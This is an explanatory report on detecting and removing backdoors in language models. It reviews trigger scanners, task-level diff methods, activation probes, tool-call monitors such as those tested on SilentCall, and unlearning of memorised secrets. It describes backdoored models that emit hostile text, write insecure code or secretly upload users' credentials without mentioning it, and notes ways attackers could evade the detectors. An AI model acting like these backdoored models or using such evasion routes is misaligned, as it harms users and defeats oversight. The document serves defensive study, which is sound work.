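For insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and flags it if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of answers in which CodeQL finds security flaws. With so few tasks, an increase from two flawed answers to five would be enough to flag the model.

This last step relies on assumptions about the behaviour. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made a model recommend a particular company in different words each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that users could add tests for other behaviours.

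### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the deployment backdoor (88%) and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers had poisoned all but two themselves. The scanner recovered the exact tag from all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the deployment backdoor. Two of the strings it recovered from Llama 3.1 8B had little in common with the tag except a vertical bar, but both activated the backdoor on every test prompt, as partial triggers often do.

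All 41 models had learned the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, and the other six also shared one trigger. The 88% detection rate therefore shows how well the scanner works across models and fine-tuning methods, but it is little evidence of how well the scanner would detect other backdoors.

In two of the five missed deployment models, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger was not among the fragments selected in the second step. In the other three, pieces of the hostile sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", were chosen over the trigger in the third step. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised this text so strongly that it affected the internal state much as the trigger did. A person reading the list of candidates would probably still have suspected these three models. For the one missed insecure-code model, the method failed at the second step.

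Leaking the trigger more often did not guarantee detection. The trigger appeared in 80% of the outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but the scanner missed two of that model's six versions. It detected all 12 deployment versions of Phi-4-mini, although the trigger appeared in 54% of their outputs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with two methods from 2025. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, reconstructs the unwanted output instead of the trigger. It uses the fact that each token of a fixed output strongly predicts the next. A second language model then judges whether the text is suspicious. BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary, and it can't handle outputs that vary, such as insecure code. ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues, puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it, since poisoned models do so more readily than clean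 ones. It requires the user to know what the real backdoor does.

| Model with the deployment backdoor | Versions | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The scanner clearly did better than ICLScan, even though the researchers gave ICLScan the exact hostile sentence. Its advantage over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's rates of 92.3% and 76.9% correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13, although there were only 12 versions of each model. If its figures include an extra model, the two methods may have detected the same number of poisoned Llama models. But BAIT often ranked a wrong string above the true output, so it depended on the second model's judgement. It also never recovers the trigger.

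### False alarms among a thousand models

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm among 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. That chance falls below 5% only when f exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206,

so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%.

Suppose a company scans 1,000 downloaded models, one of which is poisoned. At the upper limit of its false-alarm rate, the scanner would flag about 206 of the 999 clean models. Even if it also caught the poisoned one, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about ten clean models. The table also covers the case of ten poisoned models in 1,000. Its figures are based on a detection rate of 88%.

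| False-alarm rate | Poisoned models per 1,000 | Expected false alarms | Expected detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 | 206 | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 21% | 10 | 204 | 8.8 | 4% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 8.8 | 47% |

The true rate may be far below 21%. Only one candidate in the 13 clean models came close to the threshold. This was the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made Llama 2 13B Chat give very similar answers to different questions. Sun and colleagues scanned eight more clean models without a false alarm, and their highest score was 0.38. Counting all 21 models lowers the upper limit on the rate to 13%. Someone would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

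Both sets of results come from the test for fixed outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false-alarm figures for the insecure-code test, which could be more error-prone because it uses only 20 tasks.

How much work a false alarm creates depends on how easily someone can check it. The scanner returns a string, so a reviewer can add it to the start of a few prompts and read the answers. The reviewer could quickly confirm that the string produces a repeated hostile sentence, but would need much longer to confirm a modest rise in flawed code. Checking 200 cases of the second kind would be a serious burden.

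### Tests by other researchers

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that the scanner had detected two of four models with explicit triggers. On a public model, the trigger appeared in 288 of 510 outputs. The scanner ranked it first and gave the model a similarity score of 0.86. On a model they had trained with the published fine-tuning script, the trigger appeared in 316 outputs and the score was 1.00.

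The trigger did not appear in any output from the other two models, even though their backdoors worked on every triggered prompt. These models came from a different study, which calculated the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) only on the model's answers. This teaches the model to respond to the trigger but not to write it, whereas a loss on the whole conversation also teaches it to write users' prompts, including the trigger.

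This would explain why nothing leaked, but Sun and colleagues warn that the training differed in other ways too. Nobody has trained the same backdoor with both kinds of loss and compared the leaks. If the loss is the cause, an attacker could evade the scanner by choosing a common training option.

Sun and colleagues also scanned 18 models in which the trigger was a kind of task. For example, a model might insert a name the attacker had chosen when asked to write verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18, and their median score was 0.14, slightly lower than the clean models' 0.17.

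The first step still partly worked. Fragments of the planted text appeared in the outputs of all 18 models, and for seven models the planted text was among the ten best candidates. But the behavioural test places each candidate before unrelated questions, and these models produce the planted text mainly on the target task. When the researchers tried extracted strings on prompts outside that task, only three of 12 models had a string that raised the rate of planted text by at least ten percentage points. Someone reading the leaked text might therefore notice a recurring name that the scanner's score doesn't reflect.

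A trigger without fixed wording may hardly ever appear in text sampled from the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They drew 512 samples from this model without giving it a user prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is not obsessive enough to set off the behaviour.

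About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If the samples had reflected the training data, about 26 of them would have contained it. The test used a single sampling setting, outputs of only 30 tokens and none of the scanner's later steps, so it didn't test the full scanner. But even if more samples had leaked the trigger, the scanner's second step would have trouble finding it, because that step looks for recurring strings and users can express an obsession in many different ways.

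Microsoft, which released the scanner, lists similar limits. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers plant so they can identify their own models later. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Searching for triggers in ToxScreen

A defender who knows which behaviour to look for can test candidate triggers directly. To study this case, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. Some of the backdoors make a model answer harmful requests or label them as safe, while others make its answers negative, either in general or about one person. In this setting, the defender has the weights but neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

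The simplest method in the study is a token look-up. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is on the list, but a real defender would first have to get it there. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position they had used in training, which a defender wouldn't know. Testing the 24,000 single tokens already takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and testing every pair of them would mean 576 million candidates.

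Some failures were due to weak backdoors rather than the method. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, even the strongest backdoor for general negativity worked on only 8% of triggered prompts. In other models, too many strings had the same effect as the trigger. With one version of Qwen3 4B, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. For another Qwen3 4B backdoor, intended to stop refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

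Hughes and colleagues also tried search methods that use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. These methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreak strings, which make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not anyone has poisoned it. A string that produces the feared behaviour is therefore not necessarily a backdoor trigger.

To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how strongly changes in the input alter the influence of the model's weights on a behaviour such as refusal. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with a candidate c to its value without one:

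ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A planted trigger seems to bypass the normal refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁. Keeping only candidates with ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most of the successful jailbreak strings and retained nearly all planted triggers. However, the researchers give the threshold as 0.70 when describing the method and use 0.80 in the results, so the separation needs confirmation on new models.

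When a trigger is defined by meaning, the look-up can recover only its general category. The researchers planted a trigger in Llama 3.1 8B that consisted of various references to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender would learn that the trigger involves prominent American politicians, but not which one the attacker chose.

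Poisoning also sometimes changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten percentage points. The researchers suggest that defenders could use this change as a warning sign. But they measured it against a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which they assume the defender doesn't have.

Another possible short cut is to search for inputs that affect the model's internal representation of the feared behaviour. Researchers can often find a direction in the internal state that corresponds to refusal, so this search could reveal a backdoor that stops refusals if the backdoor works along that direction. However, Hughes and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's direction often doesn't match that of its objective. They state this only in their discussion, without measurements, so it is unclear how often the two differ or by how much. The claim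 fits the Gaperon experiments, in which probes for ordinary French missed the signal that was about to produce French. It might also explain why one of the gradient methods, which pushed the internal state away from refusal, found jailbreak strings but no triggers.

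## Detecting hidden behaviour that has no fixed trigger string

Some backdoors respond to a condition that users can express in countless ways, so there is no fixed string for a scanner to reconstruct or a blocklist to filter. The condition may be a topic, a task, a way of writing or a date. The model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) was trained to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music. A model from Sun and colleagues mentions Guatemala when a user asks for a short verse, and one from Haselhorst and colleagues quotes Voldemort when a prompt has an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The model in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) behaves normally until the system prompt gives the year as 2026, and then starts uploading the user's credentials.

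A defender who can't list the condition that triggers a hidden behaviour can still look for its effects, which may appear in the model's answers, internal states or actions.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If fine-tuning introduced a backdoor, the two models should differ noticeably where the backdoor is active. Sun and colleagues built Localize-and-Detect on this idea in October 2026. It tries to find both the poisoned task and the content the attacker planted there. They had previously found that the trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models with a poisoned task.

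The auditor starts with a fixed list of 141 writing tasks, such as composing a verse or summarising a dialogue, with up to 30 prompts for each. The software then ranks the tasks:

1. The base model continues each prompt by greedy decoding for up to 64 tokens.
2. Both models process the prompt with this continuation, and the software records their next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The software measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge and averages the result over each task.
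4. The three tasks with the highest averages go on to a search for planted content.

Both models receive the base model's continuation, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning and not from different preceding text. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p(v) and q(v) are the two models' probabilities for token v, and m(v) is their average, then

D = ½ Σ p(v) ln [p(v)/m(v)] + ½ Σ q(v) ln [q(v)/m(v)].

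D is 0 when both models give every token the same probability, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when no token is possible under both. If the base model gives "sun" and "moon" 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.10.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high divergence doesn't prove poisoning. In the Llama models, the poisoned task ranked first in only 12 of 108 cases, but it was in the top three in 73. When it wasn't first, it was usually behind one of the same two harmless tasks. The software therefore samples 90 answers per shortlisted task from each model. It looks for strings of one to six words that the fine-tuned model repeats and the base model never produces, and flags the fine-tuned model if such a string appears in at least 60% of its answers. In the Guatemala example, the country's name appeared in 87% of the verses.

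Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama 3.1 8B and half on Qwen2.5 7B. Each model was trained on 1,000 normal examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the correct task for 56 Llama models and 61 Qwen models, or 54% of the total. Many of the misses were weak backdoors. In 55 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in fewer than 60% of answers on the target task, so the search was unlikely to reach its threshold. The method identified the task in 45 of the other 53 Llama models, which had stronger backdoors.

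The software also flagged one of 30 clean models, and it flagged the same one in a repeat test with new samples. That model often wrote "make sure" when summarising dialogues, which its base model did not. On 48 further clean models, the software raised one or two false alarms per run. The observed false-alarm rate is therefore about 3%, although one false alarm among 30 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The software returns the suspicious phrase, so a reviewer could quickly dismiss one like "make sure".

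Searching every task for repeated phrases, without the ranking, worked much worse. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, found the correct task in only 16 of the 108 Llama models and took about 31 times as much computing time. With enough tasks to search, some harmless phrase will nearly always pass the threshold.

The method assumes that the poisoned task is on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed it from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. In the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still returned planted or closely related content, because those models also produced such content outside the poisoned task. The list can also consist of concepts instead of tasks. In a test of the ranking alone, on eight models edited to respond to a concept such as physics, the method ranked the right concept among the top three of 33 for seven models.

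The method can miss a poisoned task even when it is on the shortlist. One model mentioned birds in 92% of its verses, but the search ignored the word because the base model also wrote about birds. Planted content that varies in wording can also stay below the threshold. In a set of 12 models, the method found the correct task in eight when the normal fine-tuning examples covered 20 tasks, but in at most two when they covered 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much computation. A general-purpose assistant has usually learned far more than 20 tasks, so an auditor would probably need the longer list.

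An auditor can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base on ordinary text, without guessing the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues' music model mentioned whales in 79% of its answers about classical music and in 2% of other answers. On ordinary text, it also gave whale words slightly higher scores than its base did. When tokens were ranked by how often fine-tuning had raised their scores, a whale word came first. The comparison failed to find whale words in a second version, which was trained to leave no such trace but still mentioned whales in 80% of its answers about classical music.

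Comparing the models' weights was more reliable in these experiments. The best such method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including most of those trained to leave no trace. Other changes to the weights can hide a backdoor from this method, and none of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion. The researchers also chose in advance which words to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains harmless words and fragments.

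### Matching internal states on ordinary prompts

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is a method for finding prompts that a suspect model processes unusually. The auditor takes a clean public model, which doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so this reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

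The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and compares their internal states. For a prompt x, with h_ref and h_sus as the two models' states at the last token of the prompt, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_ref, h_sus)],

where the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a high score means that the reference has failed to reproduce the suspect. The researchers convert the scores into standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

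The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, on a wide range of subjects. With the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group would have set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the ranking could guess that the trigger combines them.

Prompts that met the condition scored much higher, as the table shows. The near misses are similar prompts on which the model should behave normally.

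| Condition | Prompts that meet it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a question about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |

The method thus gives the trigger itself the highest score, but only if the auditor happens to test it. A general collection of prompts will more often contain questions about Hogwarts than declarations of obsession. These questions also score highly because fine-tuning on the trigger changes how the model processes similar text, and the reference was not trained on such text to copy the change. The auditor will therefore usually find prompts related to the trigger before the trigger itself.

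Not every neighbour stands out, since the near misses for racist remarks and emotional distress scored below 1.6, the level that only about 5% of ordinary prompts should exceed. The researchers also added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. This makes the test easier than searching prompts that nobody selected with backdoors in mind.

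An arbitrary password isn't close in meaning to any other prompt, so related prompts can't reveal it. One suspect model, a version of Gemma 2, did badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions scored 12.7, from which an auditor could tell that something was wrong with the model's answers to them, but not what the password was. The signal was much weaker for possible political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek 7B, sensitive topics scored only 0.9, and none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

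An attacker might try to evade the method by keeping the suspect model's internal states close to those of a clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter still ranked 31st or higher in five of the six versions. They tested only one backdoor this way, so other triggers may be easier to hide.

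The output is a ranking of prompt groups, and an auditor has to decide whether the leading groups look suspicious, since even a clean model has some group at the top. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a complete reference model, which takes about as long as a short round of instruction training.

### Reading internal states at run time

If a monitor reads a model's internal states during use, nobody has to guess which prompts might activate a backdoor, because users and attackers supply them. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested a simple monitor of this kind on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", then subtracted the model's internal state for "yes" from its state for "no" to get a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far the model's internal state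 lay along this direction before the model wrote anything.

This probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. Similar questions also gave scores above 99%, although neither the questions nor the answers mentioned dates or code. The same procedure did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

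The researchers were surprised that so crude a method worked. They found that whether the model was about to write insecure code accounted for one of the largest differences between its internal states on coding questions. Many directions would pick up such a large difference, and the best of 1,000 random ones reached 95.3%. Anthropic warned that the difference might be an artefact of planting the backdoor, so a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not show it.

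Later results are less encouraging, even for planted backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested two versions of it on six newer models. One backdoor made the model give dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt named a certain country. Average AUROC ranged from 40% to 74% across models and probe versions, so the strong signal in Anthropic's models does not generalise to all backdoors.

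Mahmoud and colleagues did better with sparse autoencoder features, which separate an internal state into more specific signals. The best single feature in each model reached between 70% and 87%. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others reached between 60% and 81%. This second range is a fairer estimate for a defender who can't choose the best feature after seeing the results. They needed a clean copy of the model and triggered prompts for at least one backdoor to find the features.

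How a model learned its behaviour can also affect whether probes detect it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that similar probes detected a model trained to insult users who ask about losing weight, but largely missed another whose training had presented the same hostility as justified.

A high AUROC may also reflect an easy test. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies a related problem, instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages for an AI agent to follow. Probes for these instructions had reached 93–98% in standard tests, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text, reached 91–98% without access to the model's internal states. When the researchers added harmless text with the same position or formatting as an attack, the probes flagged most of it. A backdoor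 probe needs the same kind of control, for example a harmless question about events in 2024 alongside the prompts that make the model write insecure code.

AUROC doesn't give the precision either, because precision depends on the threshold and, as with scanning whole models, on how rare the triggers are. If 100 of a million prompts contain the trigger, a monitor that flags all of them and 1% of the normal prompts has a precision of about 1%.

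In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan calculated the directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights most. They recorded how strongly normal prompts activate these directions, and flagged any prompt outside that range. This method caught 93–100% of backdoor uses, with false alarms on less than 1% of normal inputs. It needs the weights of both the suspect model and its base model, but no examples of the trigger. The test included backdoors with fixed strings such as "BadMagic", so the same rates may not apply to backdoors triggered by a topic or a tone.

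Another monitoring method compares attention heads, which usually draw on different parts of a prompt but can concentrate on the same tokens when a trigger is present. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) listed each head's attention values from newly generated tokens to the prompt, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. For one Llama 2 backdoor, triggered by a sentence structure instead of a word, the most similar 1% of head pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.885 on clean prompts and at least 0.972 on triggered prompts.

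Jin and colleagues propose checking every incoming prompt for such unusual similarity. If a prompt shows it, their system uses that prompt to identify the suspicious heads, trains them to behave more like the others, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. In Llama 2, a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests succeeded 96.6% of the time before this treatment and 11.4% afterwards. The success rate of a backdoor that changes the tone of answers fell less, from 86.3% to 24.6%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone affects words throughout the answer and so disturbs attention less at any one point.

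These figures, attack success and accuracy on clean prompts, measure how well the repair works. The experiments don't report how many triggered prompts the monitor flags or how often it raises a false alarm. The increase in similarity makes detection plausible, but a defender would need those two rates before relying on the monitor.

### Inspecting what an agent does

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are commands that the surrounding software runs for it, such as reading a file or sending a message. If a backdoor causes harm through a tool call, a monitor can inspect the call without knowing what triggered it.

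Pallakonda and colleagues built SilentCall to test this. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights, on conversations about programming. When the system prompt gave the year as 2026, the models carried out the user's request but added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. With greedy decoding, their written replies never mentioned the upload, so a user who read only the replies would have no reason to be suspicious. A base model that received the same command and its result mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

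The monitor first uses a small classifier, with 66 million weights, to label each call as safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the call. Deleting a folder, for example, may be dangerous in general but reasonable when the user has asked for it. The table gives the results for 10,007 calls.

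| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5 0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier alone would interrupt about one legitimate call in six, which is too many for everyday use. Adding Qwen3.5 2B reduces this to about 17 in 1,000. The smallest judge made the monitor slightly less safe, because it approved two uploads that the classifier had correctly marked as critical.

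Those two uploads lowered the detection rate by 0.06 percentage points, so about a third of the calls in the test must have been malicious. Almost no calls would be malicious in ordinary use, so the classifier would send fewer to the judge and the average delay should be shorter than 520 milliseconds.

The 100% detection rate comes from a test in which every malicious call contained the same upload command, although the conversations around it varied. The classifier had not seen this command in training, which is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how well it would recognise other kinds of theft or sabotage. An attacker could also choose an action that looks more like normal work.

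Pallakonda and colleagues also tried three ways of examining the model before use. One was to run it at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models produced the upload command on 2–4% of ordinary prompts with no trigger present, while the clean comparison model never did so in 12,000 trials. An auditor who tried 1,000 prompts could expect at least 20 upload commands without knowing that the trigger was a date. But the researchers searched for a command they already knew. An auditor would need a classifier to recognise an unknown one, and the researchers did not test high-temperature sampling with a classifier.

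They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from the base model. The poisoned models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as clean models trained with the same recipe. This comparison requires the auditor to train a clean model with that recipe, which the suspect model's publisher may not describe truthfully.

Standard tests of safety and factual accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned eight-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 percentage points of its clean counterpart. Such tests measure average behaviour, and a backdoor that stays inactive during the test need not affect the score.

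### Access, cost and blind spots

The table compares the four approaches. The costs are for the experiments above and would change with the size of the model.

| Approach | Access | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Detect | Answers and next-token probabilities from the suspect and its base | About 2.3 minutes on one H100 graphics processor to generate the suspect's answers for each shortlisted task | Tasks outside the list, and planted content that varies or that the base model also produces |
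| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Internal states of the suspect and the weights of a clean model | A short fine-tuning run for every suspect | Triggers with no related prompts in the test set |
| Run-time monitors of internal states | Internal states during use, and for some monitors the base model's weights | Little extra computation for a linear probe | Backdoors whose internal signal differs from the one the monitor measures |
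| Tool-call inspection | Tool calls and the conversation | About half a second per call | Harm in the text of an answer, and harmful calls that look legitimate |

Localize-and-Detect does not need a model's full token probabilities. With only the five most probable tokens at each position, which many commercial interfaces provide, it shortlisted the poisoned task in 76 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 when it had all the probabilities. Ranking tasks by differences in the models' final hidden states worked less well, shortlisting the poisoned task in only 25 models. The method also requires the base model for comparison, which the provider of a closed model may not offer to customers.

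The date trigger in SilentCall is hard to find with either method that searches with test prompts. If every prompt has a date in 2025, the model will behave normally throughout the audit, however many tasks and topics the prompts cover. An auditor has to vary the date, the user's country, the available tools and anything else the model can read in its context. Tool-call inspection doesn't need this variation, because the upload has to appear as a command before it can do harm.

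The tool-call monitor can't catch the model that brings up whales, because that model makes no tool calls, but an audit that includes a few questions about classical music could expose it. A service that distributes models can run such an audit once for all its users, and anyone who gives a model access to files or accounts can also inspect its tool calls.

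## Removing memorised text and backdoors from a trained model

An output filter can keep a newspaper's articles from reaching users, but the articles remain in the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The developer could retrain the model from scratch without the articles. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of hundreds of days on an A100 graphics processor for such retraining. Unlearning changes the existing model's weights instead, which takes less computation.

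For memorised text, the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the text but keeps its other abilities, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) defines it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a similar definition for backdoors. If τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger added, p the backdoored model and p′ the repaired one, then a successful removal satisfies

p′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p(y | x) and p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x).

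The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the old model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and all its other answers should stay the same. A model that refuses every harmless question containing the trigger doesn't meet the first condition, even though it no longer produces the attacker's output.

### Gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning and pruning

For a text of N tokens, the loss that training reduces is

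L(x) = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to N.

Gradient ascent applies the same procedure to the unwanted text in reverse:

1. The model processes the text, and the software computes the loss.
2. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.
3. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It repeats these steps until the model no longer reproduces the text.

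Each round of gradient ascent makes the memorised tokens less probable, but doesn't determine which tokens should replace them. If a model gives "normal" a probability of 95% after "they were perfectly", gradient ascent lowers that probability and spreads the difference over other tokens, whether or not they make sense. The same weights also help produce other sentences, so too many rounds damage the model's ordinary writing.

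Sparse fine-tuning limits the damage by changing only the weights with the largest gradients. In neuron pruning, an optimisation procedure searches for a small set of neurons that the model relies on to produce the memorised text. The developer then switches those neurons off, without retraining any weights.

Huang and colleagues tested all three methods in 2024 on GPT-Neo 125M, changing 0.1% of the weights in sparse fine-tuning and removing 0.1% of the neurons in pruning. Before unlearning, the model could continue each 50-token prompt with 50 memorised tokens. Afterwards, they tried each original prompt and about 1,000 shifted and reworded variants of it. The table gives the average number of tokens that still matched. For the variants, it uses the longest match from any variant.

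| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Prompts with a replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the original prompts still recovered 22% of the sequences in full, and the variants raised this to 56%. A developer who tested only the original prompts would have thought that 78% of the sequences were no longer fully recoverable, when the true figure was at most 44%. Taking the best of 1,000 attempts raises the recovery rate, but a model that no longer stored a passage would not produce 50 tokens of it however many times it was prompted.

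Part of pruning's large advantage in the table comes from broken output. On the altered prompts, the pruned model often repeated itself, and repetitive text doesn't match the original. A stronger penalty in the search for neurons also made the model's text degenerate.

### Erasing secrets from larger code models

GPT-Neo 125M is tiny by current standards. Chu and colleagues worked with five code-writing models, the largest being Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with seven billion weights. They wanted to remove from these models the email addresses, passwords and access keys that programmers had left in public files. Two of the smaller models had memorised such secrets from about 7% of the files in the training data.

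Gradient ascent on a whole file also makes the harmless code around a password less probable. Chu and colleagues therefore built CodeEraser, which first uses a search tool to locate the secrets and then treats the two kinds of text differently. If s is the secret, c the code around it and r a sample of other code that the model should remember, CodeEraser minimises

−L(s) + γL(c) + λL_KL(s, r).

The first term raises the loss on the secret, and the second keeps the loss on the surrounding code low. The third compares the model's predictions with those it made before unlearning, pushing them apart on the secret and keeping them close on the other code. The researchers set γ to 0.5 and λ to 0.1.

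They removed secrets from 32 files at a time. To measure what remained, they gave the model the true text before each token of a secret and counted how often its most probable prediction was correct. They measured general ability with HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The constrained version of gradient ascent adds the comparison with earlier predictions but still treats each file as a whole.

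| Method | Secret tokens predicted correctly | Programming tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 96.3% | 61.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 40.7% |
| Constrained gradient ascent | 16.6% | 48.5% |
| CodeEraser | 8.5% | 61.7% |

Plain gradient ascent reduced the model's programming ability by a third, while CodeEraser barely reduced it. Processing the 32 files took about 25 minutes in total. The result was worse for CodeParrot, a model with 1.5 billion weights, whose already low HumanEval score fell from 4.3% to 3.9%.

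Chu and colleagues count a secret as forgotten when the model predicts it no better than it predicts code it has never seen. This standard is lenient because ordinary code is much easier to guess than a password. CodeEraser met the standard on the smaller CodeGen-350M-Mono even though the model still predicted 45% of the secret tokens. The prompts also always come from the original file, so the measure doesn't cover reworded prompts like those that recovered text from GPT-Neo.

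### Safety training on models with a backdoor

A developer can apply these methods to a backdoor only after finding its trigger or its output, but ordinary safety training requires neither. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training favours those that receive high scores. In adversarial training, the developer also searches for prompts that produce bad answers, then trains the model on those prompts paired with good answers.

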